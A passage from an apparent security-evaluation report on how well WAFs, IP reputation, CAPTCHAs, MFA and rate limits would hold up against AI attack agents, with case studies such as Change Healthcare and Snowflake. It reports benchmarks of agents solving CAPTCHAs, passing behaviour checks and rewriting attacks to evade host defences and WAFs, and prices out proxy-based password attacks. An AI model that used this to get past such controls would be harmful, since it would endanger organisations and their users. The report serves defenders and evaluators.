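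Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Closing was a reasonable choice for sites that held sensitive data and could not update at once, because administrators could not know on 21 October that the public exploits would fail. With hindsight, many of the sites that closed would probably have been safe online.

Emergency firewall rules are becoming routine. On 20 November, Cloudflare (2026) announced protection for all customers against ruby2shell, a flaw that lets attackers corrupt the memory of common Ruby web applications without logging in. If AI keeps increasing the number of such flaws, companies will rely on firewalls more often while they wait for patches, and will have less time to test whether each rule blocks legitimate requests.

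### Measuring how much a WAF helps

Vercel had a good way to measure its WAF's effectiveness. Ubl, who posts as cramforce, explained that the company had added a second defence on the servers themselves, which removed the attacker's ability to run code. Attacks that got past the WAF ran into this second defence, where Vercel could count them. The share of attacks that the WAF missed is then

attacks caught by the second defence ÷ (attacks blocked by the WAF + attacks caught by the second defence)

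Ubl concluded that the WAF was "very effective", but his post doesn't include the share of attacks it blocked. Even an exact share would mostly reflect simple attacks repeated millions of times. If the WAF had stopped 99.99% of 6 million attempts, 600 would still have got through, and an attacker needs only one. Counting the attackers who got through would be more useful, though it is hard to tell which requests come from the same attacker.

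The AI agents in PACEbench never got past its WAFs, and the researchers in Vercel's contest found their bypasses two months later. These results are compatible because the models of that time were much worse than specialists at defeating WAFs.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* offers a possible baseline for attacks on web applications. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks when it knew only the application's address, and 33.0% when it also knew which pages had flaws and what kind they were. If none of these applications had a WAF, adding one that blocked every exploit could lower the first score by at most 16.1 percentage points. The second score could fall further, so giving the agent the extra information would make the WAF's effect easier to measure.

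Liu and colleagues also observed agents altering their attack code to get past host defences, such as antivirus software. Host defences inspect files and programs, while WAFs inspect web requests, so the finding does not measure WAF bypasses. But both tasks require an agent to notice what was blocked and try a different version. Cloudflare describes the same behaviour against WAFs. A model asked for a database injection produces a textbook example, but if told that a WAF is in the way, it starts probing the rules and rewriting the attack.

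### Valid logins and well-formed requests

A WAF has little basis for blocking an attacker's request that looks like a customer's. In the South Korean bank attacks, for example, no single lookup seemed unusual, so a WAF that inspected each request separately would probably have let the lookups through.

A login with a stolen password is a normal login request, and a WAF cannot identify who typed the password. Five of the 15 ways in that the FBI listed for ARTEX users involved passwords, exposed secrets or partners' accounts. A WAF would have done little against those, although the bot detection sold with it might have detected an automated login.

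A firewall rule written for a specific flaw can sometimes block an attack that skips the login, as Cloudflare's rule for the SolarWinds flaw was meant to do. But someone first has to find the flaw and describe a request that exploits it, and nobody publishes such descriptions for a portal that one company built for its own suppliers. Even for well-known software, a safe rule may not exist. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* covers a group of flaws disclosed in May 2026. Existing rules dealt with some of them, but another flaw let attackers bypass access checks, and Cloudflare was still investigating whether it could write a rule for it that would not break legitimate traffic.

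Some attacks also never pass through the victim's WAF. The ConnectWise attackers logged in to Microsoft's cloud with the backup application's credential and requested access there. A WAF in front of a customer's own website would not have received any of those requests.

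## Residential proxies and CAPTCHA solvers: how IP blocking and bot checks fare

IP blocking and bot checks assess the sender of a request, whereas a WAF inspects its contents. Attackers can get around both sender checks cheaply. Prices for routing traffic through other people's home connections start at $0.80 to $4 per gigabyte, and AI agents now solve many of the puzzles websites use to block bots. These controls can still make a bulk attack on a million accounts much more expensive, but they add little to the cost of breaking into one chosen company.

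### How a website assesses a visitor

When someone opens Northmere Freight's staff login page, the company's bot-management service first checks the visitor's IP address against a blocklist and looks up its reputation score. An address that belongs to a data centre or recently sent spam scores worse than an ordinary home connection, regardless of who is using it.

The service then checks the visitor's fingerprint. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and each browser has a characteristic list. A script that claims to be Chrome but sends a different list is easy to spot. The page can also read details such as screen size and installed fonts. An AI agent that controls a real copy of Chrome passes these checks because the browser's fingerprint is genuine.

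Behaviour scoring is based on how a visitor moves the mouse, how long they pause and the order in which they open pages. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which behaviour distinguished agents better than browser fingerprints did.

The service combines these signals and typically admits visitors who look safe, blocks those who look dangerous and shows the rest a CAPTCHA. An attacker with an IP address that looks safe may therefore never see a CAPTCHA.

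Some automated traffic is welcome, such as requests from an assistant that tracks a customer's parcels. Under newer schemes such as Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The website can then verify who runs the agent and let it in. Such schemes do not expose hostile agents, because an attacker can leave requests unsigned. But if most legitimate agents signed their requests, websites could treat unsigned automated traffic more strictly.

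### The IPIDEA network

On 28 January 2026, Google said it had acted against IPIDEA, a Chinese company with one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the network grew through software kits built into other companies' apps. A device with such an app contacted one server for a list of others, then regularly checked those for traffic to pass on. Google counted about 7,400 of these second-tier servers. Free VPN apps also enrolled their users' devices.

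IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* counts 44.7 million addresses in IPIDEA's network since the third quarter of 2025. The network probably had far fewer devices, because internet providers regularly give homes new addresses. IPIDEA's advertised figures were even less reliable. The company advertised almost 1.05 million proxies in Australia and New Zealand, but a researcher quoted in iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* had seen only 50,902 of its addresses there in a week.

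Google found that more than 550 hacking groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, used IPIDEA proxy addresses in one week of January, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. The groups used the addresses to spray passwords and to reach victims' cloud applications and internal systems.

Google took down IPIDEA's domains, and Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports that this cut the number of devices available to the operators by "millions". The takedown also affected 12 related brands, but CyberScoop says it impaired only some of the infrastructure.

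### Whether the trade recovered

Many of the same addresses were soon on sale elsewhere. A few weeks after the takedown, Proxyway, a review site that earns commission through its links, bought a weekly plan from another seller. Its *We Tested Smartproxy.org’s IP Pool* reports that 38% of the 2.02 million addresses the site received matched a database of IPIDEA's addresses from January. Some matches may be coincidences, because an address can pass from one home to another. But IPinfo found that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in competitors' networks. A device can run several sellers' software, so other sellers may still offer its connection after one disappears.

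In a second takedown, on 2 July, the FBI and Google acted against the NetNut network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that it had at least two million devices. Krebs's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that customers used it mainly to copy websites, commit advertising fraud and take over accounts.

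Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* tracked 33 million addresses from NetNut's last 30 days and found 16.9 million of them on other networks within two weeks. Because home IP addresses change anyway, Layer3 ran the same comparison from early June, before the takedown. At June's rates, 17.96 million would have reappeared, so the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses from the trade, or 3% of the total, although NetNut itself went offline within about 60 hours.

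Layer3 works with proxy data and argues that Google acted mainly to protect its search results. The comparison does not depend on that argument, but it uses a single month as its baseline. Google acknowledges that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors. The residential proxy trade as a whole evidently survived the loss of IPIDEA. In June, between the two takedowns, the security company Infoblox found that residential proxy traffic was growing at double-digit rates, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Infoblox*.

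### What a home address costs an attacker

Sellers usually charge for residential proxies by the gigabyte. Oxylabs' *Buy Fast Residential Proxies* advertises prices from $4. An advertisement for a smaller seller in 中华网's *代理IP服务商NetNut因采用大规模不合规IP已被FBI查封* (2026) starts at about $0.80. These are starting prices, so a small buyer may pay more. An attacker's cost is

attempts × data per attempt × price per gigabyte

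If a login attempt at Northmere uses 100 kilobytes, trying two passwords on each of 400 accounts would use 80 megabytes of proxy traffic and cost 6 to 32 cents. If the attacker's browser loaded the full page each time, at 2.5 megabytes, the same 800 attempts would cost $1.60 to $8. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so proxies would be a minor expense for an attacker with a similar budget.

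A buyer also gets many addresses. Proxyway sent roughly seven million requests through 2.02 million addresses, or about 3.5 per address. At that ratio, a limit of ten logins a minute per address would almost never take effect.

### Lists of known proxy addresses

Defenders can collect proxy addresses too. According to Layer3, Google Search began showing CAPTCHAs in mid-2026 to visitors from known residential proxies if their browsers had no cookies or history. SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results, normally answered requests in about two seconds. After the change, its hourly average repeatedly rose to between 10 and 30 seconds, but 99.6% of requests still succeeded. Layer3 infers from the timing that the CAPTCHAs caused the delays, which would mean that a good list of proxies slowed SerpApi but did not stop it.

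Since about 11 September, Google has also given some suspected scrapers false results (Rijo, 2026, *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*). A blocked agent can try another address, but one that receives plausible false data may not realise anything is wrong. A bank could answer suspicious bulk lookups the same way, but it might misinform a genuine customer.

Blocking proxy addresses would shut out many innocent people, because the owner of a hijacked television shares its address. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a report on how common this is in the United States. If each of the 20 million connections were a separate home, about 15% of the country's roughly 130 million households would be affected. At that rate, if Northmere had 200 people working from home in the United States, a strict block would lock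 out about 30 of them. The real share is probably lower because addresses change, but a challenge is still safer than a block.

### AI agents on CAPTCHAs

Claims that AI cannot solve CAPTCHAs go out of date quickly. In May, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. In December, *COGNITION* (2025) found that models solved an average of 42.3% of puzzles on the first try. The models recognised objects reliably and cheaply but struggled with exact positions, order and counting.

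By February 2026, leading models could solve some of the older CAPTCHAs almost every time. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro always picked the right animal from a set of pictures. Leading models succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on a harder puzzle that requires swapping two tiles to complete a row.

The researchers then designed 27 new types of puzzle, many of which depend on motion, depth or careful dragging. People solved 98.8% of these puzzles, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved only 5.9%. But the researchers kept only types for which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, failed more than 70% of a trial set, so the low scores partly reflect how the puzzles were chosen. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores are weak evidence of how they would do.

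Newer tests also check how an agent reaches its answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 90%, when only the answer counted. A second version covered eight of the families and also required the agent's recorded clicks and drags to fit a plausible way of solving the puzzle. On those eight families, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the second version, with 45%.

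That gap narrowed within months. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* tested agents on nine families of behaviour-checked puzzles from *HLL*. With the same ordinary agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 11% and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 67%. With software the researchers wrote for the purpose, GPT-5.5 passed 80%. With the ordinary software, GPT-5.5 failed 30 of 90 tasks, and in 13 of those it had the right answer but still failed the behaviour check.

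An attacker may not need a leading model to solve CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types and scored only the final answer. Two people averaged 94.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 69.2% and GPT-5.4 reached 49.4%. Training on similar puzzles raised a small open model's score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Before training, many of its failures were procedural, because it submitted an answer only about a fifth of the time. The trained model's score fell to 51% on one unfamiliar collection of puzzles and 20% on another, so a website can still benefit from changing the type of puzzle.

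| Test | Date | People | Best AI result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, new puzzles | February 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9%, GPT-5.2 | Answer |
| *HLL*, basic version | June 2026 | No figure | 90%, Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer |
| *HLL*, behaviour-checked version | June 2026 | No figure | 45%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answer and behaviour |
| *CaptchaArena* | September 2026 | 94.1% | 71.7%, small trained model | Answer |
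| *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* | October 2026 | No figure | 80%, GPT-5.5 with special software | Answer and behaviour |

These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do better. But progress is uneven, and in *DarKnight* (2026) Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of a set of CAPTCHAs from the dark web. The tests also leave out most of what a commercial bot check uses, including the visitor's IP address and history, so an agent that solves the puzzle might still fail the check.

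### What a solved puzzle costs

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu et al.) argues that even a 50% pass rate is a critical failure, because one success lets an agent in. That is right if an attacker needs to get past the puzzle only once, but in a bulk attack the cost of each pass matters more.

GPT-5.5 with the ordinary software used about 24,000 tokens and 167 seconds per attempt at a puzzle. If tokens cost what they did on Zero Energy, about $2.30 per million, an attempt costs 5.5 cents and a solved puzzle about 8 cents. The table compares two attacks in which every login attempt requires a new puzzle. It assumes 100 kilobytes of proxy traffic per login and ignores the extra traffic for the puzzles.

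| Attack | Proxy traffic | Solving the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 800 guesses at Northmere | $0.06 to $0.32 | About $66 |
| One leaked password on each of a million accounts | $80 to $400 | About $82,000 |

To a criminal who wants Northmere's data, $66 is a small expense, although solving the puzzles one after another would take about 56 hours. But in the bulk attack, if one leaked password in a thousand still worked, the attacker would pay about $82 for each of 1,000 accounts, compared with 40 cents or less without the puzzles. Many shopping or streaming accounts are probably worth less than $82 to a thief.

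These costs will probably fall as smaller models improve, and attackers can already use services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Harder puzzles don't necessarily make an attack expensive. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the 519 new puzzles for $6.50 in total, or about 40 cents per solved puzzle, although the researchers present the $3,122 cost of testing GPT-5.2 as ruinous for attackers. A website's best protection against a model like Gemini 3 Flash is to notice the roughly 30 failures before each success.

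### Device attestation and the volume of attempts

A website can also require device attestation, in which a security chip in the visitor's phone or laptop signs a statement that the device is genuine, and often that nobody has tampered with its software. The website can then limit attempts per device instead of per IP address. If Northmere allowed ten login attempts a day from each device, 800 guesses in one day would require 80 devices. At an assumed $100 per used phone, they would cost $8,000, though the attacker could reuse them elsewhere.

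Attestation verifies the device but not who operates it, and an AI agent can control a real phone. Attestation also shuts out people with old or unusual devices unless the company gives them another way to log in, which an attacker could use too. It works better for a company that issues its own laptops than for a shop that has to accept any customer.

Even if every visitor looks genuine, the total number of attempts can reveal an attack. If Northmere normally saw 40 failed logins a day, 800 more in one day would stand out, whatever addresses they came from. Spread over a month, they would add only about 27 a day, which staff could easily miss, but the attacker would give up speed, one of the main advantages of using AI agents.

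### IP reputation in a sealed range

In a cyber range cut off from the internet, IP addresses have no history to score. The agent's machine uses a private address with no record of spam or residential use, and the agent has no proxy service to buy from. To test IP reputation there, a builder would have to invent scores for a pool of addresses and charge the agent for each new one. The results would depend heavily on the scores and prices the builder chose.

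CAPTCHAs are easier to include because researchers can run the puzzles on their own servers, as Zhang and colleagues did. But commercial bot checks also use data from visitors to many other websites. A test network with only the puzzle could measure how well an agent solves it, but not how often a real service would show it to that agent.

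## Change Healthcare, Snowflake and how many organisations enforce these controls

A cyber range without multi-factor authentication (MFA) is unrealistic only if the companies it represents have MFA. In a UK government survey from late 2025, 47% of all businesses and 90% of large ones used it on at least some systems. But a company can use MFA widely and still have logins that need only a password. In 2024, attackers used such logins to break into Change Healthcare, whose policy required MFA, and into the databases of more than 100 Snowflake customers. A realistic model of a large company would therefore have MFA on most logins and a few exceptions for the agent to find.

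### The remote-access portal at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between US pharmacies, doctors and insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US healthcare company, bought it in late 2022. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024), then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told a Senate committee that criminals had used compromised credentials to log in to a Citrix portal on 12 February 2024. The portal let staff open their work desktops remotely and did not have MFA. The intruders moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after first logging in, released ransomware.

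UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* adds that the intruders gained higher privileges, reached the Active Directory server and copied health data between 17 and 20 February. Agents in The Last Ones must take much the same steps, but they start inside the network, after the point where MFA would have mattered at Change.

UnitedHealth did not know how the attackers had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres, which halted claims and payments across the country. Witty approved a ransom of $22 million, according to CyberScoop. Reuters' *Hack at UnitedHealth's tech unit impacted 192.7 million people* (2025) takes its figure for the number of people affected from the US health department's website. AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024), a guide for family doctors, calls it the largest known breach of health data in US history.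 The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

UnitedHealth employed more than 1,300 people in information security and spent about $300 million a year on it. Both its own policies and Change's required MFA on internet-facing applications. Experts at Change had even published articles in 2022 urging the healthcare industry to adopt such measures, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). But UnitedHealth had inherited the old server in the acquisition, and about 16 months later it was still working to bring it up to standard.

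The policy may also have allowed exceptions. Ron Wyden (2024), the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, quoted Witty's testimony to a House committee that some older systems might have other security controls to compensate. Wyden concluded that UnitedHealth had apparently waived MFA for servers with older software, whereas the company described an unfinished upgrade. Either way, anyone who judged the company by its written policy would have overestimated its protection. Witty knew of no audit that had found the problem, and in October 2024 Wyden (2024) was still asking whether auditors had ever reviewed the server.

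Wyden called the attack "completely preventable". MFA would probably have stopped this login, because the portal required only a password, which the attackers had. They might then have tried to trick an employee into giving them a code, or looked for another way in. Wyden also argues in his letter that the lack of MFA was unlikely to be the only lapse, since access to one server should not force a company to rebuild its systems.

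Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, had a similar gap in 2021. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that ransomware attackers had apparently entered through an old VPN profile that required only a password and was not supposed to be in use. In early 2026, the FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 firewalls with passwords alone.

### Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers

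Snowflake runs cloud databases where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. In 2024, a criminal group logged in to many of these databases with the customers' own passwords. Mandiant, an incident response company owned by Google, calls the group UNC5537. Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Some had been stolen as early as November 2020 and still worked more than three years later. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Snowflake and the investigators maintained that nobody had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

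The often-quoted figure of about 165 counts the customers whom Snowflake and Mandiant warned of possible exposure. Computer Weekly quotes Mandiant's Charles Carmakal as saying that the group had accessed over 100 customers' systems since at least April 2024. The group downloaded their data, demanded money and advertised the data for sale.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* lists missing MFA first among three main factors Mandiant identified. The stolen passwords were also still valid, and changing them would have made the stolen copies useless even without MFA. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* adds that the customers had not restricted logins from untrusted locations. Such a restriction is a simple form of conditional access.

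This is better evidence for MFA than the reports on ARTEX, because the attackers already had working passwords and the investigators examined many victims. Mandiant's description implies that none of the compromised accounts had MFA. Suppose MFA made no difference, and 5% of the customers whose working passwords the attackers held were using it. The chance that 100 victims would all lack MFA would then be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If more customers used MFA, the chance would be smaller.

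The calculation assumes that the victims were independent and that the attackers chose them without regard to MFA. If the attackers skipped accounts with MFA, it protected those accounts partly because easier targets were available, as in the FortiGate campaign. The victims also lacked location restrictions, so we cannot tell from the attack how much either control would have achieved alone.

### What Snowflake made compulsory

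Snowflake had let customers decide whether to use MFA. After the attacks, it made MFA compulsory in stages. Snowflake says it enforced MFA by default for people in new customer accounts from October 2024 and raised the minimum length of new passwords from 8 to 14 characters. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out the later stages. Snowsight, in the table, is Snowflake's web interface.

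| Scheduled date | New requirement | Logins that could still use only a password |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | MFA for people who log in to Snowsight with a password | People using other tools; older accounts for programs |
| May to July 2026 | MFA for all newly created human users; no passwords for newly created program accounts | Existing users outside Snowsight |
| August to October 2026 | MFA for all human users with passwords; no passwords for any program | Trial accounts, and reader accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders |

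During the first stage in the table, an employee could set up MFA for Snowsight and still log in with only a password through a business intelligence tool, which makes charts and reports from the data. An attacker who stole the password could have logged in the same way. A survey of how many people had set up MFA would have counted this employee as protected.

Snowflake originally planned to block password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved the final date to October 2026, two and a half years after the attacks began, partly because customers found the earlier timetable too complex. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that finds users who do not meet the new rules and lets customers extend their deadlines.

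Programs that log in with stored passwords probably explain much of the delay. A person can enrol a phone in a few minutes, but a company has to find every such program and give it another login method, such as a cryptographic key. Keboola, whose data service connects to Snowflake, scheduled its own change for September 2026. Its *Snowflake Blocks All Password Authentication* warned customers that any connection still using a password would stop working.

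Other vendors' MFA rules have exceptions too. ServiceNow's *Multi-factor Authentication enforcement* describes a policy for the company's workplace software that is on by default in both test and live systems. But some connections between programs do not require MFA, and a customer's administrator can narrow the policy. A vendor's announcement that MFA is compulsory is therefore weak evidence that every login at a particular customer requires it.

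Even complete MFA coverage would not have stopped every theft of this kind. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who phoned employees, posing as IT support, and stole large amounts of data from their companies' Salesforce systems. An employee who believes the caller may complete the MFA check on the attacker's behalf. A range needs simulated employees to represent that attack, but only a login page and a list of stolen passwords to represent the Snowflake attack.

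### How many organisations and users have MFA

The best recent figures by size of organisation come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. The share with two-factor authentication, the most common form of MFA, rose from 40% to 47% in a year. Among micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, it rose from 35% to 43%. Micro businesses are by far the most numerous, so the overall figure mostly reflects them.

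The 90% figure for large businesses, those with at least 250 employees, comes from a sample of only 155 and has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The survey also counts a company if it has any two-factor authentication for its networks or applications. UnitedHealth would have qualified in February 2024 if at least one of its many systems had MFA.

Identity providers can count users instead. In *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, Liu (2025), who works for Okta, analysed billions of logins by employees of Okta's customers. In January 2025, 70% of these users logged in with MFA, and 14% used a phishing-resistant method, up from 8.6% a year earlier. Text-message codes were slightly more common, at 15.3%. Companies that pay for Okta have invested in managing logins, so MFA use is probably lower among all companies.

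| Group | Share with MFA | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All UK businesses | 47% have some | Late 2025 |
| UK micro businesses | 43% have some | Late 2025 |
| Large UK businesses | 90% have some | Late 2025 |
| Workforce users of Okta | 70% used it | January 2025 |
| Okta users in organisations with 4,000 to 19,999 employees | 71% used it | January 2025 |
| Okta users in transport and warehousing | 42% used it | January 2025 |
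| Administrators at Okta's customers | 91%, then 100% | January 2024, then August 2025 |

In the UK survey, larger businesses were more likely to have MFA, but Liu found that a smaller share of users had it in larger organisations. Both can be true because a company with thousands of employees almost certainly has MFA on something, but it also has more departments, acquired businesses and old applications where some employees can still log in without it.

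Industry also matters. With 400 employees, Northmere Freight would count as a large business in the UK survey, so it would very likely have some MFA. But if it matched the Okta average for transport and warehousing, only 168 of those employees would use it. That average may combine companies that have nearly complete coverage with companies that have none, and the two would need different ranges.

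Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) puts MFA use at 91% among administrators and 66% among all users. Okta then made MFA compulsory for logging in to its administrator console, and by August 2025 every customer administrator used MFA. The rule did not cover users in general, and the rate among all users rose by only about four percentage points in the year to January 2025. Part of that rise may come from a revised counting method.

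Okta's figures measure MFA use, which is weaker than enforcement. Okta counts a user who logged in with MFA during the month, even if other logins required only a password. An attacker with that user's password could still get in through any login page that accepts it alone.

Insurers and incident responders also collect information about MFA, but neither group sees a typical sample. Insurers learn about companies that apply for cover, and only 10% of UK businesses have a specific cyber insurance policy. Incident responders mostly see victims, who probably have weaker controls than average. However, responders can check whether MFA covered the login the attacker used, which is not possible in a telephone survey. Huntress made this check after the June 2026 spray against Microsoft 365.

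### Lockout, conditional access and web application firewalls

Coverage of the other controls is much less clear. The UK survey's list of 15 security measures does not include account lockout, conditional access or web application firewalls (WAFs). Its nearest equivalent to conditional access is a rule that staff may use only devices owned by the organisation, which 66% of businesses reported having. Only automatically blocking other devices would stop an attacker with a stolen password, and some of these businesses may simply tell staff not to use them.

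The survey also found that 74% of businesses had firewalls covering their whole network. Most of these firewalls only control which connections may enter or leave, so the figure does not show that three quarters of businesses have a WAF.

Vendors' default settings give a rough idea of how common lockout and WAFs are. Lockout is on by default in Microsoft's cloud login service but not in older Windows networks, so a range should follow whichever system it imitates. Cloudflare filters requests even on its free plan, so many websites probably have at least basic filtering. Defaults don't show how strict a company's settings are, or whether the filter on its main website also covers its old supplier portal.

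A company's list of its systems would be more useful than another yes-or-no survey question. For each login page, the list would show whether MFA applies, how many failed logins lock an account and which devices may connect. Range designers could then base their controls on averages from many companies' lists. Each list would need to include systems the security team had forgotten, which a scan of the company's internet addresses could help find.

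### Why 99% coverage can leave a company open

UnitedHealth told the Senate that it stopped more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. If the login of 12 February was the only attempt that succeeded in a year, the company stopped about 99.9998% of attempts and still suffered the largest known breach of its kind. A rate calculated over attempts or accounts weights each one equally, but an attacker can try them all and use whichever works.

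Suppose an attacker has a large collection of leaked passwords, and that for any given account there is a 5% chance that the collection contains the current password. MFA stops every login that it covers. If a company has k accounts without MFA, and accounts are independent of one another, the chance that the attacker gets into at least one is

1 − 0.95^k

The table applies this to Northmere, with its 400 accounts, and to a company with 10,000.

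| Accounts without MFA | Coverage at Northmere | Coverage at the larger company | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.75% | 99.99% | 5% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.96% | 19% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.8% | 64% |
| 100 | 75% | 99% | 99% |

Both companies could truthfully report 99% coverage, but the attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one break-in at Northmere and a 99% chance at the larger company. The larger company would need 99.96% coverage to match Northmere's risk. Raising its coverage from 0% to 99% would hardly reduce its risk of at least one break-in, but it would reduce the number of accounts the attacker could use.

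The 5% is invented, and it is probably too low for the accounts that companies overlook. Nobody changes the password of a forgotten account, so a copy stolen years ago may still work, as it did at Snowflake's customers. However, some accounts would give an attacker little, unlike the Microsoft test account whose password Midnight Blizzard guessed, which led to the email of senior leaders.

Some exceptions do not appear in the coverage rate. An identity provider can count only logins that pass through its service. If an old portal checks passwords itself, its users are missing from both the protected and the unprotected totals, and the company may see a rate of 100%. Okta's 2024 report also leaves out test accounts. That is reasonable for measuring how employees log in, but it excludes the kind of account intruders used to get into Microsoft.

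Many organisations also overlook their suppliers. Only 15% of UK businesses, and 48% of large ones, had reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Each supplier that logs in to Northmere's systems with only a password adds another account without MFA.

AI agents could make such exceptions easier to find, because they can examine neglected systems with little human effort. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, says there may be an unprecedented rise in incidents. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, quotes him as putting the blame on vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated "for far too long", not on new AI methods of attack.

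### Which networks a range should represent

A range without MFA is a fair model of many small companies, since more than half of UK micro businesses have no two-factor authentication, but it is a poor model of most large ones. A range with MFA on every login would also be unrealistic, because it would leave out exceptions like those at Change Healthcare. Evaluators who want to estimate the risk to large companies therefore need at least three versions of a network: one without MFA, one with MFA on most logins and a few exceptions, and one with MFA on every login.

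An overall estimate then depends on how common each kind of company is:

overall chance of entry = sum of (share of companies of each kind × agent's chance of entering that kind)

As an invented example, suppose an agent can enter 40% of large companies without MFA, 30% of those with exceptions and 10% of those with complete coverage. Based on the UK survey, 10% of large companies have no MFA. If the other 90% all had complete coverage, the agent would enter 13% of large companies. If half of that 90% had exceptions, it would enter 22%, and if all of them did, 31%. The agent's skill is the same in each case, so evaluators who measured it correctly could still misjudge the risk by more than a factor of two if they didn't know how common exceptions are.

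The share of companies with exceptions to MFA is therefore one of the most important missing numbers. The UK survey has no question on whether MFA covers every login. Until somebody measures that share, evaluators could report the agent's result on each version of the network separately, so that each company could use the result for the version most like its own network.

The right mix also depends on what evaluators want to estimate. If they want to estimate the share of UK businesses at risk, most of their ranges should represent tiny companies, many of which have no MFA. If they want to estimate how many people could lose their data, large companies should get much more weight, because one breach like Change's can affect more people than thousands of breaches at small firms.

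The exception should also be hard to find. If a range's only login page lacks MFA, the agent does not have to search, and the network is in practice the same as one without MFA. At a large company, an attacker may have to check hundreds of systems to find an old portal and then match it with a password that works there. A range with many protected logins and one forgotten portal would test that search, and the number of protected logins would affect how long it takes.

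## Whether cheap parallel agents wear these controls down

The tedium of checking hundreds of login pages for one forgotten portal has long protected companies from human attackers. AI agents don't get bored, and one operator can cheaply run many at once, so they could make controls that mainly waste an attacker's time much less effective. This is a serious problem for limits that count attempts by IP address and for filters that an attacker can test repeatedly. It is much less of a problem for per-account limits and for logins that require a well-protected secret, though agents may still find a way around those.

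### The argument that friction is losing its value

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. They wrote that language models run at large scale "grind through these tedious steps quickly", so defences that rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", while hard barriers remain important.

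That passage concerns protections inside software, not logins. One of its examples of a hard barrier is loading the core of an operating system at a random place in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which part to overwrite. Mythos Preview got past this on Linux by finding a second flaw that revealed the location, so a hard barrier does not always stop a capable model. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but Linux's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a working attack.

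Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) extended the argument to company networks. Its examples of friction are extra machines an intruder must pass through, rate limits, services moved to unusual port numbers, and MFA by text message. It recommends controls that hold "even when the attacker has unlimited patience", such as login credentials tied to a device, tokens that expire, and network connections that don't exist. Anthropic based its priorities on which controls it had seen hold and which had degraded, but the post contains no measurements of either.

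ASIS International's *Defending against online fraud in the age of agentic AI* goes further, calling agents' patience infinite and high-friction defences "useless", and points out that ordinary models can solve 80% or more of CAPTCHAs. But "useless" is too strong, because patience doesn't give an attacker more guesses at a locked account or make a phone cheaper.

### What each control counts

The effect of adding agents depends on what a control counts or demands:

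| What the control counts or demands | Examples | Effect of adding agents | What gets an attacker past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per source | Rate limit per IP address | More attempts, if each agent has its own address | More addresses |
| Attempts per account | Account lockout; limit on code guesses | None, because the agents share one allowance | A weak password, or more accounts to try |
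| Requests to the whole service | Service-wide rate limit | None, because the agents share one allowance | Time |
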